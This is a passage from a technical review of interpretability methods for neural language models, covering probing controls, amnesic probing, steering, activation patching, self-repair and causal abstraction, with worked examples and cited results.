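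The probing data probably contributed to this. It contained only ten bases, and the same bases appeared in both the fitting and test examples. A probe for $B^D$ therefore had to assign values to only a few dozen combinations of base and position, which even a random nonlinear network can spread over its 384 dimensions. Darade and Thorat suggest why training would then make the quotient easier to decode even though the model does not use it. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so operations required at the output positions also run at the digit-position token, where they may produce related quantities as a by-product.

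Darade and Thorat claim only that the route they tested does not deliver the quotient found at the digit-position token. Their search for a smaller circuit found one that kept about a fifth of the candidate attention connections and still got 93.4% of answers right. In that circuit, the number, the base and the digit position reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. They did not work out how the output positions combine these inputs, so the model may well compute the quotient there.

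### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Earlier work had already raised the concern that a probe's success may reveal little about the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns it from its own training data. They introduced the control that Wang and colleagues later used, a second probe trained on a random label for each word, and called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, a linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random labels. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have done nearly as well on the real labels by memorizing words.

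*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the random task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control, so the best strategy there is memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how much information it takes to transmit the labels along with the probe, which penalizes a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the original idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control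 in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A selective probe shows that the activations carry a property, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's final layer and measuring how well the model then predicted words. They deleted one set of probe directions after another, as Lasri and colleagues later did for grammatical number, until probes did no better than guessing the most common class. In the following results, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

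| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction at all. The full distribution over words also barely changed, so the null result is not limited to the top prediction.

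The effect of removing phrase boundaries depends on the layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, accuracy fell most at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. BERT seems to use the boundaries in its middle layers and then carry them to the last layer, where they no longer affect its predictions. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the table that BERT does not use phrase boundaries.

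Later work revised the results more for the properties that BERT did seem to use. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. For two of the three properties, deleting the same number of random directions did more damage than deleting the chosen ones, so the original method could not show that the property itself mattered. That method had removed hundreds of directions from a 768-dimensional space. LEACE removes far fewer, and using it to erase any of the three properties had a larger effect than deleting random directions. But the effects were much smaller than in the original experiments. Erasing the 12-class part of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 90.2%, whereas the original experiment lowered it to 61.9%.

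### Truth, losses and taxonomies in recent models

In language models, a probe's direction can combine features that the model uses with others that it mostly ignores. Tiwari and colleagues took apart a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the stream as a sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$ of 16,384 learned directions $d_i$ with activations $f_i$. The probe's score is then approximately

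$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

One can rank the features by $|w\cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each one matches the probe's weights, or by their actual contribution, which also depends on $f_i$. Tiwari and colleagues removed features chosen in different ways and counted how many answers changed.

| Removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
| --- | --- | --- |
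| 16 features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features that match the probe and to which the output is sensitive | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features matching the probe's weights best | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best match the weights moved the probe's score three times as much as those in the row above, but flipped half as many answers. However, deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something along that direction. The features that contributed most to the probe's score also flipped the most answers. The experiment is good evidence against inferring a mechanism from a probe's weights, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the probe direction.

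Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found no clear effect for a whole direction. They studied the realization effect from behavioral economics, in which people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still only on paper and less once they have settled it. They computed a mean-difference direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, each describing the same outcome once as open and once as settled. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction.

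They then added this direction to the stream at the last token while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. Across 648 prompts, the median change in the wager was zero at every strength they tried. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs, and it rose even when they subtracted the direction. So the direction showed no sign of controlling the wager.

To test whether the intervention could work at all, Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was realized or on paper. Steering strongly toward "realized" raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. This test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts repeated the instructions. If steering barely affects what the model reports about the feature, its failure to affect a wager is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

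In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared decoding and steering across several models and subjects. They fitted linear maps from the representation of a name, such as "Paris", to that of its parent category, "France", and derived a direction for each parent. To intervene, they subtracted the direction for France at every layer and added the one for Germany. They counted the intervention as successful if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

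| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: decoded | Llama 3.2 3B: steered | Qwen3 14B: decoded | Qwen3 14B: steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, Qwen3 14B's directions identified the right parent 80% of the time but changed the prediction only 12% of the time. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned in one domain often decoded parents in another, but steering with them mostly failed there.

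Qwen must still use some representation of these categories, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the examples that the models answered correctly. The table shows that these particular directions give weak control over the answer. The degree of control also depends heavily on how the directions are found. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions from a standard linear classifier succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 56% for those from the new method.

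### What a null result can mean

Removing a probe's direction can have little effect even when the model's answer is the property the probe reads. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small four-layer models, including transformers, to report whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by at most about 5% on this task and on a related one. Taken at face value, this would mean the models do not use the quantity they output.

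The explanation is redundancy. Suppose the stream stores a label $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$. If the model reads the second coordinate, its output doesn't change, and a new probe fitted to the altered activations also works perfectly. Jiang fitted such probes, and they recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. When Jiang kept deleting directions until probes failed or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone, the transformer lost 94% of its above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced that accuracy by 0.1%.

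Defeating every linear probe should not always take that many directions. When there are two classes, deleting the mean-difference direction is enough, by the equal-means theorem. In the example $(y,y)$, that direction is $(1,1)$, and deleting it sets both coordinates to zero. But the direction is hard to estimate accurately, as the failed deletion in Gemma-2-2B showed. Sparse autoencoder features raise a similar problem, since several may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026) therefore prefers adding a feature's direction to removing it, though this can push the stream into states that ordinary inputs never produce.

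Researchers disagree about whether to fit a new probe after removing a feature. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) argues against it because the model's weights stay fixed, so the model cannot learn to find the information elsewhere. This objection is fair when the model's accuracy falls, because a new probe may find a copy of the information that the model never used. It is weaker after a null result, because the model may have been using a remaining copy all along, as in Jiang's example. The null result is therefore uninformative if a new probe can still find the feature.

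Jiang found one case in which new probes failed after the deletion of 23 directions but the model still performed perfectly. It was a single training run of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The deletion was at the last layer, where presumably only normalization and a linear readout remain. If that readout still gave the right answers, some linear boundary must have come close to separating the classes. It is therefore more likely that the new probes missed this boundary than that the model did not need the property.

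An analyst can also delete the wrong direction. Analysts often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting a probe. To convert the probe's weights back, they divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation $\sigma$, so a coordinate with $\sigma=0.01$ has its weight multiplied by 100. The activations may hardly vary along the resulting direction, in which case deleting it removes almost nothing. This happened in a pretrained Mamba model, where the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while deleting 256 probe directions lowered it by 89%. An analyst can detect the problem before any ablation by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions.

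The base-digit experiment largely avoids these difficulties. Darade and Thorat replaced everything the output positions read from the token, so they did not have to find the right direction or every copy of the feature. They also found that the same patch could change nearly every answer when the donor differed in digit position.

Finally, the behavioral test may be too narrow to detect the feature's effect. A model that tends to answer with round numbers might still wager 100 francs even if its probabilities changed, so a median of zero in Walsh and Barkett's experiment could hide an effect. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to different wagers would be more sensitive.

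A test can also require an effect that the feature could not produce. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of steering along related directions made the model more accurate on 1,273 questions. But erasing the feature with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while random erasures had almost no effect. Liu found that the direction overlapped heavily with a general difference between correct and incorrect reasoning. The model apparently relies on something in that direction, even though steering along it does not produce the right answer.

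## How interventions locate a computation, and how they mislead

Patching, or swapping activations between runs, can show that those activations affect the answer, but finding where the model computed the answer takes several different patches. If a patch at layer 3 changes the verb, it might be because the residual stream after layer 3 is enough to determine the verb, because layer 3 wrote the decisive change, or because one head or MLP in layer 3 computed it. Patching the whole stream directly supports only the first explanation.

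### What a recovery curve supports

In a hypothetical example, a four-layer model reads "The songs the ministers admire". An analyst replaces the entire residual stream at "admire" with the stream from "The song the ministers admire" and measures what fraction of the model's behavior on the singular sentence this recovers.

| Patched after | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
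| Recovery | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

We know both ends of this curve in advance. Patching the embedding changes nothing, because "admire" has the same embedding in both sentences, and patching after the last layer has its full effect, because the prediction then depends only on the patched vector. The 0.9 is informative because it means the stream at "admire" after layer 3 nearly determines the verb, even though the other positions still come from the plural sentence.

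The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 must come from layer 3's attention. An MLP can't produce a rise because it reads only the stream at its own position. Once that stream is replaced with the one from the singular sentence, the MLP produces the same output as it did in that sentence, so patching just before the MLP gives the same result as patching just after it. The curve would be flat across an MLP even if that MLP did all the difficult computation. The low recovery after layer 2 is also ambiguous. Information about number may not have reached "admire" yet, or layer 3's attention may have overwritten the patch with the plural. The bracket-sequence study found a sharper rise, and Batson's arithmetic patching in Qwen showed a more gradual one.

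Patching single components in layer 3 adds what the curve leaves out. Suppose it gives these results:

| Patched at "admire" in layer 3 | Recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Attention output | 0.8 |
| MLP output | 0.5 |
| Attention output, with the MLP's output held at its value in the plural run | 0.3 |

The last row is an example of path patching, which changes what a component passes to some later components but not to others. Of attention's total effect of 0.8, 0.3 reaches later layers directly and 0.5 goes through the MLP. (In a real model, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total, because the components are nonlinear.) So attention delivers the number, and the MLP turns part of it into something that later layers use. Patching one head at a time, and then only what that head copies from "song", would show more precisely how attention delivers the number.

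Work on GPT-2 small shows how precisely interventions can locate a computation. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model usually continues with "Mary". To do so, it represents whether the repeated name came first or second. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained one direction at each location to carry this information and counted how often a patch along it produced the predicted name. At the last token, the patch succeeded 11% of the time at the input to layer 8, 48% at that layer's attention output, 0% at its MLP output and 69% at the layer's output.

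This is good evidence that layer 8's attention writes most of the information, but it doesn't identify a single head as the source. Each head alone scored 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. A score of 0% could also mean that training failed to find a good direction.

Interventions on whole layers and whole token streams also show that what the stream contains can differ from what later layers use. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school math problems. Skipping a layer in the second half at earlier tokens had almost no effect on what the model computed at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The same layers still mattered for predicting the next token at their own position. In an arithmetic example on the 8B model, replacing one token's stream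 with an uninformative average stopped mattering from about the middle layers onward, so a late stream can contain an operand that no later layer will use. Most of these measurements used only ten problems, but Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, report something similar in a GPT-style model, where suppressing attention to other positions generally changed predictions less the later the suppression began.

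### Relevance without class information

A component can be necessary for subject-verb agreement without carrying any information about the subject's number. Suppose one component writes the value $c=2$ wherever a verb should come next, and a later component multiplies it by the subject's number $n$, which is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The model chooses "are" if $s=c\,n$ is positive and "is" if it is negative. The first component's output is the same for singular and plural subjects, and its input may be too, so a probe for number can fail on both the input and the output.

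If an analyst sets $c$ to zero, $s$ is 0 for every sentence and the model can no longer choose. Mean ablation and patching from the other class both leave $c$ at 2, because the average and the other class's value are also 2. The table compares $c$ with the pointer $q$ from the attention example, which selects the noun that the verb belongs to, and with a component that carries $n$ itself. The comparison assumes that the two values of $q$ are equally common, as are the two values of $n$.

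| Component supplies | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Patch between "song" and "songs" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, $c=2$ | Choice lost | No change | No change |
| Pointer, $q=\pm1$ | Choice lost if the nouns differ in number | Choice lost if the nouns differ in number | No change |
| Number, $n=\pm1$ | Choice lost | Choice lost | Verb flips |

An analyst who only patches between classes would therefore miss both the constant and the pointer. A patch can reveal the pointer if the two sentences require different nouns. Only zero ablation has an effect for the constant, but it is also the crudest of the three interventions. It may break the model simply by giving later components inputs unlike those they received in training.

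Zero ablation also changes the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect for one late head in Pythia-160M in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. On the tokens where this head contributed most, zeroing its output always lowered the factor by which the model divides its final residual stream. Patching in the head's output from unrelated text lowered that factor 91% of the time. For another head, zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

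Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three interventions on one scale. Take two prompts $x$ and $x'$ from opposite classes, and let $m$ be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on them and $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$ their difference. Any value that an analyst could give the neuron on prompt $x$ is then

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta .$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its own value, at 0 it has no class signal, and at −1 it has the other prompt's value. If the activations are 5 and 3, zeroing the neuron on the first prompt means $\lambda=-4$, far beyond a full swap. On the second prompt it means $\lambda=+4$, which exaggerates the class signal instead of removing it. The same ablation can therefore hurt one class and help the other, and its average effect over both could be close to zero. The scale covers only class information, so $\lambda$ is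 undefined for the constant component, where $\Delta=0$.

### When a patched direction creates its own effect

Patching a single direction, rather than a whole component, introduces a further error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector $v$, the analyst computes

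$$h_B' = h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B\big)\,v .$$

For the patch to have an effect, the activations must differ along $v$ and later components must respond to $v$. These properties can come from two unrelated directions. Let $u$ distinguish the prompts but have no effect on the output, so that $Wu=0$ for the weights $W$ that read the activation. Let $d$ affect the output but have the same value on both prompts. With $v=(u+d)/\sqrt2$, and $u$ and $d$ at right angles, the patched output is

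$$W h_B'=W h_B+\tfrac12\big(u\cdot h_A-u\cdot h_B\big)\,W d .$$

The difference along $u$ determines how far the patch moves the activation along $d$. Patching $u$ alone or $d$ alone would do nothing.

For example, a network might store an input $x$ as three hidden values, $(x,0,x)$, and output twice the second value plus the third, so that its output is $x$. The first value is unused, and the second is zero for every input. Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the third value, which normally carries $x$ to the output.

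Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in the hidden activations of GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, on the task with "Mary" and "John". Earlier analysis had found no significant role for this MLP. The table shows how much the model's preference for the correct name fell, as a percentage of the original logit difference, and how often the answer flipped.

| Patched at the last token | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
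| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. MLPs leave room for this discrepancy because their hidden layers are usually wider than the residual stream. This one has 3,072 hidden activations and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activation space have no effect on the MLP's output.

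Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that a legitimate direction will usually overlap with directions that later weights ignore, so losing some effect after removing the unused part proves little. Everyone agrees that the third hidden value in the small network carries $x$, yet they find that the part of it that later weights use, on its own, moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

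That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Patching along a subspace uses a unit vector, which gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5. The misleading direction has the same connected part apart from its length, so it would also pass the test, and the small network therefore can't settle the dispute.

Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. They argue that because only 4.2% of answers flipped, the search had failed to find any relevant structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share such a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference would matter.

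The comparison with the whole MLP is more useful for locating a computation than either argument. Patching the whole MLP did not weaken the right answer, which suggests that the MLP doesn't normally pass on which name came first. Makelov and colleagues consider it possible but unlikely that the MLP holds two copies of this information that cancel exactly. An analyst who finds a causal direction in a component should therefore also patch the whole component.

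### Activations outside their normal range

The patch in the small network worked by producing a combination of values that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. If a class's activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both belong to it, but a patch that takes one coordinate from each gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. The paper also reports shifts away from natural activations with mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and learned alignments. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later components, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

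In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether analysts can tell these cases apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to determine whether an intervention had succeeded because of them.

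On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one was a poor test for false successes, with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later neurons to the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This detected false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

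Learned directions were especially vulnerable. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were present during the search and pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes were due mostly to those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had prevented that search from using the main directions of variance or the genuine direction. The problem is probably rare in ordinary patching and more common when an optimizer searches for any direction that works.

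### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because later components can compensate for its removal. A component's direct effect on a logit is what its output contributes through the final readout with everything else held fixed. Its total effect also includes the responses of later components. When these responses compensate for the removal, the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a component can also disrupt others that depend on it.

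In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer as a result, and later MLPs that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the answer's lost logit.

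Rushing and Nanda found weaker and less regular self-repair when they removed single heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely between tokens, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the repair needed no other head or MLP to respond. It came from the final normalization, which divides the stream by a factor $S$. If ablation lowers this factor to $S'$, the remaining contributions grow:

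$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

With a logit of 10, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2-0.51=-0.31$. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted, and that most of it isn't a response to damage. In four chat models judging statements true or false, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Many later neurons and directions always opposed them, in proportion to their signal. When Ahmad and colleagues varied that signal, 68 of 81 later directions changed their contribution along a roughly straight line, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths.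 Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions whose weights promoted or suppressed words for true and false, so the proportion that oppose the signal may differ among other directions.

Layers also oppose each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, neighboring layers add vectors that point partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Changing the strength of one layer's output changed how strongly the next layer corrected it. Some of what a probe reads after layer 12 may therefore be gone after layer 13.

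How to interpret an ablation depends on whether a later component is a counterweight or a true backup. Suppose a head adds 5 to the preference for "is" and a later neuron acts as a counterweight, always cancelling 40% of that. Removing the head lowers the preference by 3, which is all the model gains from it. Now suppose the neuron is instead a backup that is normally silent and adds 4 when the head is missing. Removing the head then lowers the preference by only 1, although the head supplies all 5 in the intact model.

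Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads, which take over when the main heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the correct name, and earlier work had documented eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified these backups with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

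The response also depends on what the analyst removes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that backup heads in Pythia-410M contributed more when the heads they back up were removed completely, but not when only the direct input they receive from those heads was removed. Path patching and full ablation can therefore give different results for the same head, and both results can be correct.

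### Editing a fact and finding it

Meng and colleagues (2022) located factual recall with tracing, a form of activation patching, and then changed facts by adding a simple update to an MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits also work in layers where, according to tracing, the fact isn't stored, so tracing a fact to one layer doesn't establish that editing that layer is the best way to change it.

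The form of the update explains how this can happen. It replaces the weight matrix $W$ with $W+ab^{\top}$, so an activation $h$ now produces

$$(W+ab^{\top})h=Wh+(b\cdot h)\,a .$$

To make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, one chooses $b$ so that $b\cdot h$ is large for prompts about the tower and close to zero for others, and chooses $a$ so that later layers produce "Rome". For this to work, $h$ must distinguish prompts about the tower from others, and the layer must be able to affect the output, but it need not be the layer that originally supplied "Paris".

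Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. Their experiments on facts are weaker evidence than their algebra, because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, as Wu and colleagues point out, and a direction fitted to one pair would probably not work for others. More recently, Liu and Chen planted pathways in a model, which illustrates that a small change to a model's weights can add a mechanism that plays no part in its normal answers.

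### Methods that look for what a component computes

Circuit probing examines a component's output because the input can contain a variable that the component ignores, or contain the information needed to compute it in a form that no linear probe can combine. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) search one attention or MLP block for neurons that compute a chosen variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They leave the weights unchanged and train a mask that switches neurons on or off. The training favors small sets of neurons whose combined output points in similar directions when the variable has the same value and in different directions when it doesn't.

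Two tests evaluate the selected neurons. In the first, a classifier gets one example output for each value of the variable and labels new inputs by the most similar example. The second test removes those neurons from the full model and checks whether the model's behavior changes.

In one experiment, a small transformer computed $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113. It could have squared the numbers and subtracted, or multiplied $a+b$ by $a-b$. Circuit probing found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ but neither $a+b$ nor $a-b$, and linear and nonlinear probes gave the same result. In another experiment, a model learned two tasks that both required $a$ modulo 29, while only the first required $b$ modulo 31 and only the second required $c$ modulo 23. Nonlinear probes also decoded the variable that the current task didn't require, but circuit probing and linear probes did not. Removing the neurons for $a$ destroyed performance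 on both tasks, whereas removing those for $b$ or $c$ left some performance on the task that didn't require that variable.

Because a block has so many possible subsets of neurons, the search might find one that sorts the training inputs by chance. The held-out test and the ablation help rule this out, but the ablation is conclusive only if the selected neurons do nothing else.

Causal abstraction starts from a complete hypothesis. The researcher writes down an algorithm, such as "find the subject, store its number, choose the verb", and matches each of its variables to part of the network's state. If the match is right, changing the variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network should lead to the same answer. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used to study months in Llama, learns the match. With an invertible map $A$ and a matrix $D$ that selects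 the coordinates assigned to the variable, the patched activation is

$$\hat h=A^{-1}\big((I-D)\,A(h_{\text{target}})+D\,A(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

If the feature is the subject's number, the target might be the "song" sentence and the source might be the "songs" sentence. The patched model should then predict "are". The researcher trains $A$ on many such pairs and reports the success rate on new pairs.

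Causal abstraction allows nonlinear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, but standard tests use a linear map, which seems too restrictive for a layer whose input shows no linear separation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, essentially any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. A sufficiently powerful map can identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself and output an activation that gives the required answer.

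Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for the "Mary" and "John" task to Pythia models with random weights, with 100% accuracy. They also closely matched it to fully trained models too small to do the task. The flexibility of the map also affected where a computation seemed to be. On a task of judging whether two equalities agree, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear maps.

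The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. A nonlinear variable that the analyst specifies in advance, such as the product $x_1x_2$ in the two-neuron agreement example, also leaves the map no freedom to adapt. For more flexible maps, a sensible control is to train the same kind of map on a randomly initialized copy of the model. If it does just as well there, the match is not evidence of what the model learned.

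### An order of tests for a layer with low input separation

Suppose linear probes can't detect whether the subject is singular or plural in the residual stream at "admire" at the input to layer 3. The tests that take the least work come first, since they help choose the interventions.

1. **Probe the output and the added vector.** Probe the stream after layer 3's attention and again after its MLP, and probe what each of them adds. If number appears only in the attention output, attention probably brought it in. If it appears first in the MLP's output, the MLP probably combined features that were already there. Probing the added vectors separately helps when unrelated variation in the full stream hides a small new signal.

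2. **Probe other positions and nonlinear combinations.** Number may be linearly decodable at "song" or at an intermediate word from which layer 3 copies it. At "admire" itself, test products of features that seem relevant, and then a small nonlinear probe with plenty of held-out examples. A failure here is not a reason to stop, since the layer may supply a pointer or a constant.

3. **Patch by class.** Exchange the whole output of layer 3's attention between matched singular and plural sentences, then do the same for its MLP, and measure the logit difference between "is" and "are". If the verb changes, patch smaller parts, and treat an effect from one direction with suspicion if patching the whole component has none. If nothing changes, compare sentences that call for different nouns, and try mean and zero ablation. Removing likely backups at the same time can uncover a head that looks unimportant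 on its own.

4. **Trace paths.** Patch only what a head reads from "song", through its values and then through its queries and keys, to separate what it copies from how it chooses where to look. Then pass the head's changed output to one later component at a time while the others keep their original input. If the effect on the verb disappears when a particular MLP doesn't receive the change, that MLP is part of the route.
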